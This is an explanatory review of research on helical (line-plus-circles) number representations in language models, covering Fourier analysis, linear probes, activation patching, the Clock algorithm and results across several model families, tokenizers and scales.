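# How far helical number representations generalize across language models, tokenizers and scales

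## What a helical number representation is, and what counts as finding it again

A helical number representation is a pattern in a language model's internal vectors in which one direction tracks how large a number is and several circles track its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the pattern in three open models of six to eight billion parameters (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and argued that all three use it to add. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern, or parts of it, in many more models. They use different methods and take vectors from different places inside the model, so two groups can appear to have found the same thing when they have not.

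### From text to vectors

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word, a digit, or sometimes a whole number. The model has one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's embedding, which is usually a list of a thousand or more values. The embedding of the token "47" is the same whether the text is about 47 sheep or a 47-page contract.

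The model's layers then transform these vectors in sequence. Each layer produces a new vector at every token position, called the hidden state, which, unlike the initial vector, depends on the text so far. Attention components copy information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately. At the end, the model converts the last position's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

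Four tools do most of the work in this field.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. The first few directions often give a usable low-dimensional picture of the whole set.

The Fourier transform over the number index detects repetition. Put the vectors for 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in order, and each coordinate becomes a signal running along the number line, which the transform breaks into waves of different periods. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, write it as

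F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1,

where e(n) is the embedding of n, N is how many numbers there are, and ν is the frequency, equal to 1/T for a wave of period T. The squared length of F(1/T) is the power at that period. A Fourier spike is a peak in this power that stands out from the neighbouring frequencies.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some property, say n mod 10, from weighted sums of a vector's coordinates. Raw accuracies are misleading to compare when the number of classes differs, because a blind guess is right half the time for remainders by 2 and a tenth of the time for remainders by 10. Fu and colleagues therefore report Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T), where T is the number of classes. Kappa is 0 at chance and 100% for a perfect probe, so an accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 10% at T = 2 and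 50% at T = 10. Probes on embeddings can also memorize their training data, since a model has only one embedding for each number. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) therefore tested their probes only on numbers absent from the probes' training. They also checked that the probes scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings shuffled among the numbers.

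Activation patching tests whether a model uses what a vector contains. Suppose a model correctly completes "47 + 25 =". The researcher saves the hidden state at the token 47, runs the model again on "12 + 25 =", and overwrites the state at 12 with the saved one. If the logit for 72 goes up, the saved state carried something the model's answer depends on.

### The formula, and the number 47

Kantamneni and Tegmark began by running GPT-J on the integers from 0 to 360 and collecting the hidden states after the first layer. They preferred these to the embeddings because earlier work had shown that the first layer matters a good deal for numerical tasks. The Fourier transform had strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10. PCA gave the other half of the picture: from 0 to 99 the first component rose in roughly a straight line. (At 100 it broke off sharply, which implies that GPT-J represents three-digit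 numbers differently.) A line plus some circles was the natural thing to try, and they wrote the hidden state for a number a as

h(a) = C B(a), with

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number a. C, the only learned part of the formula, is a matrix with nine columns, one for each value, and each column is a direction in the model's hidden-state space. The formula describes an ordinary helix when it has a single period. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the four-period version a generalized helix because its four circles share one linear direction.

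The number a = 47 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, which is half a turn, so it sits at 180° on the T = 2 circle. Dividing it by 5 leaves 2, which is two fifths of a turn, or 144° on the T = 5 circle. Dividing it by 10 leaves 7, which puts it at 252° on the T = 10 circle. On the T = 100 circle, it is 47 hundredths of the way round, at 169.2°. The table gives its coordinates (cosine first, then sine) beside those of 57 and 48.

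| Part of B(a) | 47 | 57 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 47 | 57 | 48 |
| T = 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| T = 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) |
| T = 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) |
| T = 100 | (−0.98, 0.19) | (−0.90, −0.43) | (−0.99, 0.13) |

47 and 57 agree on six of the nine coordinates, everything to do with the last digit. They differ in the linear coordinate and in both coordinates of the T = 100 circle, where 57 is 36° further round. 48 is almost the reverse case. It is a close neighbour of 47 on the line and on the T = 100 circle, but on the T = 2 circle it is at the opposite point. The formula thus keeps two notions of closeness at once, closeness in size and likeness of the final digit. (The T = 2 "circle" is only a pair of points, since the sine of a whole number of half turns is always zero.)

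To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark used PCA to compress the hidden states to 100 dimensions, fitted the nine columns by linear regression, and mapped the result back to the original number of dimensions. The circles all have radius one in the table, but in the fitted model those with longer periods are larger. The fitted circles lie mostly at right angles to one another.

The T = 100 circle has weaker support than the others. Kantamneni and Tegmark were wary of low-frequency components, and they included this one partly because it was large and partly because they assumed beforehand that a model trained on decimal numbers would have it. They also fitted the helix only to the numbers 0 to 99, where a circle of period 100 turns exactly once, so the fit can show that the hidden states bend round in a loop but not that the loop repeats.

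### Three ways of cutting up a number

All of this assumes that 47 has its own vector, and whether it does depends on the tokenizer. Three tokenization schemes are in common use.

The oldest approach tokenizes numbers the same way as other text, with byte pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full, so only frequently written numbers become single tokens. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example of 710, which may get a token while 711 does not. In GPT-2's tokenizer, according to *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023), every integer up to 521 is one token. Some larger integers have no token of their own, though all the years from 1930 to 2020 do. Longer numbers are split unpredictably. For example, 2249 becomes 2|249, 2250 becomes 22|50, and 2251 becomes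 225|1. Fu and colleagues count 819 single-token numbers below 1000 in GPT-2.

Later developers tokenized numbers by regular rules. Some gave every digit its own token. Others gave every integer from 0 to 999 its own token and split longer numbers into three-digit chunks from the left. In an example from *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), 2164 becomes 216|4. The chunk 216 then stands for 2160, and a helix position computed for "216" describes 216 rather than 2164.

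Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, use the sum 347 + 231 = 578 to show the difference between whole-number and digit-by-digit tokens. With frequency-based tokens added, the sum splits like this:

| Scheme | Prompt | Answer | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based number tokens | 347, +, 231, = | 578 if it has a token, otherwise two pieces | GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia |
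| Three-digit chunks | 347, +, 231, = | 578 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Single-digit tokenization | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 5, 7, 8 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to 2.5, Phi-3 |

The cell in the first row is doubtful because it is unclear whether Pythia has a single token for 578. Baeumel and colleagues group Pythia with Llama 3 as a model that produces 578 in one step. But Kantamneni and Tegmark report that Pythia-6.9B's unbroken run of whole-number tokens ends at 557, so you would have to check the vocabulary to be sure about 578. They report ranges of 0 to 361 for GPT-J, counting tokens that include a preceding space, and 0 to 999 for Llama 3.1 8B. They kept both addends below 100 so that every operand and sum would be a single token in all three models.

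Models in the same family can split numbers into tokens differently. Llama 2 and Phi-3 use single digits, while Llama 3 and Phi-4 use three-digit chunks. The first OLMo used plain byte pair encoding, whereas OLMo 2 has a token for every integer up to 999. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* lists DeepSeek-V2 as a single-digit model, but Fu and colleagues count a thousand number tokens in DeepSeek-V3. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, note that OpenAI's recent open models also have tokens for all one-, two- and three-digit numbers. Single-digit models differ slightly from one another. The token lists in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) show 10 as two tokens in Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 but as three in Mistral and Phi-3.5, whose tokenizers put a separate space marker in front.

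Single-digit tokenization changes where to look for a helix. Gemma 2 has number embeddings only for the digits 0 to 9, so it has none for 47. Those ten points make only one turn of the T = 10 circle, so they cannot show whether the pattern repeats. If such a model represents 47 on a helix, it must build that representation in its hidden layers, at the position of the 7, after attention has brought in information about the 4.

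When a tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a probe at the last digit can get the remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 right merely by recognizing the token, because that digit alone determines all three. For a two-digit number, size and the remainder modulo 100 are better tests because they require both digits. Llama 3 has a single token for "347", and nothing about that token shows that the number ends in 7, so a model that encodes the last digit must have learned it.

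### Five things "the helix generalizes" can mean

Fu and colleagues call Fourier spikes universal, and Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, call number representations "almost perfectly universal", but the two groups measured different things. People who say the helix generalizes could be making any of at least five claims. From weakest to strongest, these are that other models show the same Fourier spikes, that remainders are separable in their number representations, that their number vectors have matching similarity structure, that they use the helix causally, and that they run the same algorithm on it.

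Any vector that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2, so Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 may mean little more than that the last digit makes some difference. Fu and colleagues found these peaks in every system they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, models that are not transformers, and the older word embeddings GloVe and FastText. They found the same peaks without using a model, in counts of how often each number occurs in a body of text. The peaks are a reason to look further, but they are weak evidence that a model has learned anything about arithmetic.

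Separable remainders are a stricter criterion, which requires a linear probe to recover n mod T from the vector of n for numbers outside its training set. Fu and colleagues proved that a spike at period T is necessary for this but not sufficient. Even a successful linear probe does not show that the numbers lie on a circle. A probe for remainders by 10 can use up to nine dimensions, and it will do well if the ten groups of numbers form distinct clusters in any arrangement. On a helix, the clusters must go around in order, with the numbers ending in 7 between those ending in 6 and those ending in 8. A circular probe tests for this order more directly by projecting each vector onto a plane and reading off the angle.

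Two models have matching similarity structure when numbers with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other. The usual method, representational similarity analysis, measures how similar the vectors are for every pair of numbers, such as 47 and 48, in each model, then compares the two sets of similarities. Because it compares only the relations among numbers, the models can have vectors of different lengths that point in unrelated directions. Štefánik and colleagues applied this method to the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families, and for every pair of models the number tokens scored higher than a random sample of other tokens.

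A match between two models' number representations is hard to rank by strength. It reflects the whole arrangement of the numbers, which is more than being able to read a number's remainder does, but it doesn't show what that arrangement is. Two models that both placed their numbers along a straight line would match very well, though neither had a circle. A match is evidence about helices only when separate evidence shows that at least one of the two models has a helix.

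Spectra, probes and similarity scores describe what information a vector contains, but they do not show whether the model uses it to produce its output. Activation patching can show this. Instead of the saved hidden state for 47, the researcher inserts the vector given by the fitted formula C B(47). If this restores the right answer about as well as the original state does, then the nine coordinates contain most of the information the model needed, as Kantamneni and Tegmark found for addition. The conclusion applies only to the task tested, since a model could use its helix for addition and a different method for division.

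The strongest claim is that different models run the same algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose one called the Clock, which earlier researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition. It adds numbers by adding their angles on each circle. On the T = 10 circle, 47 is at 252° and 25 is at 180°. These add up to 432°, which is the same position as 72°, the angle for every number ending in 2, including the sum, 72. In their account of GPT-J, a few attention heads move the helices for both addends to the last token, MLPs in the middle layers combine them into the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into logits.

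Models that share a helical number representation may still do arithmetic differently. Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers with circular number representations use a method they named the Pizza instead of the Clock, and Nikankin and colleagues have argued that large models do arithmetic with a collection of neuron-level rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the individual components only in GPT-J. For Pythia and Llama, they showed that the hidden state at the end of the prompt fits the helix for a + b, which they consider compelling evidence for the Clock. This is good evidence that these models build a helix for the answer, but they could build it by another method.

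## Causal tests in individual models

Researchers have intervened on the number representations of only a few language models, and they understand GPT-J best. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%, and all three were less accurate with larger addends. Each sum came after a short instruction ("Output ONLY a number." for GPT-J and Pythia), and the models did clearly worse without it.

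### Patching in a fitted helix

The main experiment is activation patching on pairs of sums that differ in the first addend, such as 47 + 25 and 12 + 25. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 100 pairs of sums the model could already do and measured the average rise in the correct answer's logit at each layer.

They compared five replacement vectors. The first is the real hidden state for 47, which gives a rough upper limit on how well the others can be expected to do. The helix vector comes from the fitted nine-term formula, and the circle vector comes from the same formula without its linear term. The polynomial vector comes from a formula in a, a², a³ and so on up to a⁹, which can bend but has no built-in repetition. The PCA vector keeps only the first nine principal components of the real state. PCA is a demanding baseline because it imposes no formula on where the numbers lie.

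The table gives GPT-J's results on addition and five other tasks. The second column shows how much the real state raised the right answer's logit, and the others give each substitute's increase as a percentage of that. Each figure comes from the layer where that state or substitute worked best. A percentage above 100 means the substitute raised the logit more than the real state did.

| Task | Real state (logit rise) | Helix | Circle | PCA | Polynomial |
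|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix clearly beats PCA. The circles alone do nearly as well as the full helix, so the linear direction adds little here. The results for subtraction look much the same.

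The helix performs worse than PCA on division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on the equation x − a = 0. On division, the polynomial ties with the helix, so that result gives no reason to think the circles matter for dividing. The equation is the oddest case, because solving it only requires copying a, yet the helix recovers only about two thirds of the real state's effect, and nine PCA directions do only slightly better. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J's number representations probably contain further structure that the helix misses, though they remain confident that the model uses the helix to add.

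Several controls support that confidence. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA when used to patch in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had a negligible causal effect, so the formula does not fit just any data. Deleting the helix directions from GPT-J's hidden states hurt addition about as much as deleting the whole state.

The experiments fit the helix only to addends up to 99, just before the break in GPT-J's representation, so they do not show that 147 lies on the same helix as 47. The period-2 Fourier spike is also fragile, appearing when the analysis covers 360 numbers but not when it covers 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the period-2 circle because it mattered in the patching tests and because many neurons respond to it.

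### The Clock algorithm, step by step

The Clock adds numbers by adding their angles, but a hidden state contains coordinates, and adding angles by way of coordinates takes multiplication:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

On the T = 10 circle, 47 has coordinates (−0.31, −0.95) and 25 has (−1, 0). The identities give (0.31, 0.95) for their sum, which is the position of every number ending in 2. The same calculation on the other circles shows that the sum is even, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and lies 72 hundredths of the way round the T = 100 circle. The correct sum, 72, fits all of these results, but so does 172, which differs from it only along the linear direction because every period in the helix divides 100.

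Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of GPT-J, whose 28 layers they number from 0 to 27, has four steps:

1. The model represents each addend as a helix at that addend's own token. The first layer matters a good deal here, since the fits work much better on its output than on the raw embeddings.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
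4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with some help from attention heads, convert that helix into logits.

The evidence for the last three steps comes from patching ever smaller parts of the model. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark classify eleven of these heads as carrying the addends, five as writing the answer, and four as doing some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' effect. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b reproduces the last token's hidden state better than 27 PCA directions do.

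Kantamneni and Tegmark then tested individual neurons. GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums when all but about 1% of its neurons were held at their average values. The inputs to the remaining neurons vary periodically with a, b and a + b, most often with periods near 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of the performance. The period of 100 has better support here than in the fit to the addends, because the sums run up to 198 and so cover almost two full periods.

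Kantamneni and Tegmark identified which MLPs receive the two helices and which produce the helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the multiplication in between. They suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities for this step. Their explanation needs separate evidence, because small transformers that add by the Pizza method also start and end with circular representations but compute the sum differently.

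A side experiment suggests that a model uses circles as well as a line because the line alone is too imprecise for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99, and the fit was close (R² = 0.997). But adding positions along the line and taking the nearest number as the answer gave the right result less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time.

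GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with this account. When it gives a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer are always strong candidates. Errors of −10 were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is evidence against a failure to carry as the cause.

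"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" traces heads, MLPs and neurons only in GPT-J. Its appendices show that the fitted helix for an addend also works in Pythia and Llama, and generally beats the other fits. At the last token, the helix for a + b works well in Pythia but noticeably less well in Llama. The paper says Llama probably uses a modified method and points to its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the hidden state. GPT-J and Pythia have simpler MLPs with one reading per neuron.

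### Removing frequencies from GPT-2-XL

The first causal evidence came from GPT-2-XL, an older and smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260 until it answered 99.74% of unseen sums correctly. They treated the logits for the numbers 0 to 520 as a signal along the number line and split it into waves, rather than fitting a helix. Then they removed, from the output of every attention or MLP component, the part that would add waves of certain frequencies to those logits. Their cutoff is a period of 10.4, so the high frequencies include periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, and the low frequencies include all longer periods.

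| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 5.94% correct | 99.12% correct | 35.89% correct |
| High frequencies | 27.08% correct | 78.36% correct | 98.10% correct |

The errors differed in kind as well as number. Without low frequencies in its MLPs, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in its attention outputs, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly determines its remainders. Their roles overlap, though, since removing high frequencies from both does far more damage than removing them from either alone.

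This division of labour differs from the one in GPT-J, where MLPs contribute most to building the sum. The models themselves may differ, and GPT-2-XL had also been fine-tuned on addition alone. The method could also explain part of the difference, because the filter acts on what a component contributes to the logits, and an earlier component may have computed that information. In GPT-J, for example, some late attention heads output an answer that earlier MLPs have computed.

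To find out where the waves come from, Zhou and colleagues also trained the same architecture on addition without first pretraining it on text. This model reached only 94.44% accuracy, often missed by one, and showed no Fourier spikes in its embeddings or logits. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached 53.95% when trained the same way, but 100% on all five random seeds when they gave it frozen pretrained number embeddings and trained everything else from scratch. Pretraining on text had evidently put something useful for addition into the embeddings. But those embeddings contain more than their Fourier components, so the experiment does not isolate the waves as the cause of the improvement.

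Their evidence for other models is weaker. In GPT-J and Phi-2, with four worked examples in the prompt, they found similar spikes in the outputs of attention and MLP components but did not remove any. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 they had only the answers, and between 87% and 100% of the errors were multiples of 10. That is what you would expect if these models used circles of period 10, but failing to carry a digit also produces errors of this kind.

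### Counting months in base 10

Llama 3.1 8B was the weakest case for the Clock in 2025, but it has since become one of the best-studied. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Months seem suited to a circle of period 12, and earlier researchers had found that language models arrange them in one. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle at the token for the month. But at the last token, where the model works out the answer, they could not reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18.

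To find the month six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this with distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small set of directions in the hidden state such that swapping the values along them between two prompts swaps the answers. When they moved these values from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer but different totals, such as 3 and 15 for March, produced different numbers. For some questions that Llama gets wrong, moving the values often produced the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October, which shows that the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month.

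Sometimes the transplanted 14 came out as 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not need to represent hundreds when it counts months. Circles alone would also produce this result, because 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

They then trained probes on ordinary addition to find circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, two more than Kantamneni and Tegmark used. By changing the positions on these circles, they could steer Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours to chosen values, although the probes had not been trained on such questions. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to do this, and the steering still largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January", so the circles at layer 18 influence the answer without fully controlling it.

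Feucht and colleagues also found the neurons that do the adding. Twenty-eight neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its total, write strongly into the directions that carry the sum. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 94.6% to 24.1%, while setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero cut it only to 86.4%. On month addition with offsets up to twelve, accuracy fell from 81.3% to 36.8% without the 28 neurons and to 77.8% without the others.

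The activation of each of the 28 neurons follows a wave with a single period, and the neuron writes to the circle with that period. No single neuron contains the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector pointing roughly at the position for 22 on the T = 5 circle, and the neurons for periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their circles. Some neurons read one addend with one half of the gated MLP and the other addend with the other half, then multiply the two readings. The trigonometric identities require products of this kind. In plain addition, however, all 28 neurons mix both addends in both readings, so this evidence is only suggestive.

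The weekday results are messier because the transplants between weekdays and sums match only if Monday counts as 5, and Feucht and colleagues do not claim to know how Llama numbers the days. Their neuron analysis also covers only one layer of one model.

### Rules of thumb and circles

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied much the same models but described them very differently. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on all four arithmetic operations and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make the correct answer slightly more likely. In Llama 3 8B, for example, one neuron responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and slightly raises the logits of the numbers in that range, including the correct answer, 158. Other neurons respond when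 the first number is even or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number.

Nikankin and colleagues analyzed Llama 3 8B in detail. Keeping 200 neurons in each of the 16 middle and late layers was enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. They matched 91% of those neurons to a rule, counting a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped sufficiently with the prompts the rule covered. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the relevant prompts by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. They attribute the remaining accuracy to the many other rules that apply to the same sum. When they switched off neurons chosen by the rules relevant to a particular prompt, accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons, in both sizes of Llama.

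Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute made of sparsely active units, called features, and traced how these features interacted as the model added 36 and 59. The model combines pathways to reach 95. One estimates the size of the sum, using a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Another finds the last digit with what the researchers call a lookup table, in which a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

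The same lookup feature is also active in contexts with no written sum, such as when Haiku predicts the year of a journal volume from its volume number. In one such citation, the researchers swapped it for the feature that adds 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good causal evidence for the last-digit pathway. The full circuit diagram is less certain because it describes the substitute model, which only approximates the real one.

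I see no mathematical conflict between the rules about remainders and a helix. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so if the hidden state lies on a helix, that input is a straight line plus some waves when plotted against the number.

Suppose a neuron's weights make its input peak at numbers ending in 5 on the T = 10 circle. Numbers ending in 4 or 6 then reach 81% of the peak, so with a threshold above that level, the neuron activates only for numbers ending in 5. Examining only the neuron would reveal this rule of thumb but miss the circle in the hidden state, and vice versa. The 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fit both descriptions, since each follows a simple periodic rule and together they produce the correct angle.

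Other rules fit the helix less easily. A neuron that responds only to answers between 150 and 180 can't be explained by a wave of period 100 alone, because the wave would also respond between 50 and 80. Combining the wave with the linear direction could produce the single band, but the helix does not predict that such neurons should be common. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features and regard them as one part of a larger mechanism. They also found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that operation, which suggests that much of the machinery is separate even where the operations share a number representation.

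The disagreement is about how models get from the addends' helices to the sum's helix, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. A model could rotate one helix by the angle of the other, or it could memorize the result for each pair of last digits and write it onto a circle. There are only 100 such pairs, so both methods can give the same last digit every time, and patching in the finished helix works equally well with either. The experiments therefore give much stronger evidence that several models represent addends and sums as helices than that they use the Clock to compute the sums.

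### Families and sizes with causal evidence

One direct comparison suggests that the causal role of the circles varies a lot between model families. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions that control the answers of Gemma 4 12B, a model that reads both text and images. Intervening on only the 11 directions most closely aligned with Fourier waves recovered 23% of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B.

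Tokenization may explain part of the difference. Gemma writes its answers one digit at a time, so just before the answer it must predict the tens digit, whereas Llama outputs the whole number at once. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 carry no information about the tens digit. The two models also differ in other ways, including size and training data, and Juan and colleagues describe Gemma's number representation as more distributed.

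| Model | Parameters | Number tokens | Result of the interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned on sums | 1.5 billion | Frequency-based | Addition fails without high or low frequencies |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | Frequency-based | The helix works for addends and sums, with the main components identified |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | Frequency-based | The helix works for addends and sums |
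| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Three-digit chunks | The helix works for addends and less well for sums; 28 neurons add on circles |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | Three-digit chunks | Neurons with simple rules matter; no test of a helix |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | Single digits | Fourier directions recover 23% of the effect |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Last-digit features change the answer; no test of a helix |

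The strong results for circles or helices come from four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, all of which have tokens for whole multi-digit numbers. One of the four was specially trained to add. None of these studies patched in a helix or removed Fourier components in a Qwen, OLMo or DeepSeek model, so the evidence for those families comes from spectra, probes and comparisons of embeddings.

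## Comparing number embeddings across model families and sizes

Activation patching takes a lot of work for each model, which helps explain why researchers have applied it to so few. Number embeddings are much easier to study because they are rows in a table that comes with the model's weights, so researchers can extract and compare them without running the model. Surveys of these embeddings cover the DeepSeek and OLMo families, which the patching studies left out, and several models that are not transformers. However, the embeddings describe only what enters a model, and later layers may change some of that information or not use it.

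### The same spectrum in very different models

Fu and colleagues computed Fourier spectra for nine pretrained language models. Five are transformers: GPT-2, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The other four are Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear. They replace some or all of the transformer's attention, which uses every earlier token, with a mechanism that keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. xLSTM is a modern version of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design from 1997. Kimi-Linear relies largely on linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation.

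The comparison also includes GloVe and FastText, two sets of word vectors that predate large language models. Each gives a word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur around it, and neither can write text.

Fu and colleagues divided each spectrum by its median across frequencies to put them all on one scale. All eleven spectra had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The result does not extend to the helix's fourth period, 100.

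Peaks appear in the number embeddings of a very wide range of systems that process text. But the frequencies of numbers in text produce the same peaks, so Fu and colleagues treat a peak as weak evidence about the model itself.

A toy example from Fu and colleagues shows that two sets of number embeddings can have identical Fourier power at period 10 even though a linear classifier can recover the last digit from only one of them. Suppose each number's embedding is a single value, 5 times its last digit plus B times the number of complete tens in it. If B is 0.03, then 47 has the value 35.12, 57 has 35.15 and 48 has 40.12. Numbers with the same last digit sit close together, and a linear classifier can separate the ten last-digit groups by cutting the line in nine places. If B is 31, the three values are 159, 190 and 164. Now 47 is much closer to 48 than to 57, the groups are mixed together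 along the line, and no linear classifier does much better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The Fourier power is the same in both cases because changing B shifts the averages of all ten groups equally.

### Remainders by modulus and model size

Probing can distinguish these two situations. Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models and tested them on held-out numbers, using ten-fold cross-validation with three random seeds. The table gives Cohen's kappa as a percentage for each divisor. The third column gives how many numbers below 1000 have their own token.

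| Model | Parameters | Number tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 819 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | 9.6 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 819 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | 4.0 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 35.2 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
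| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 877 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | 60.6 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 1000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
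| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

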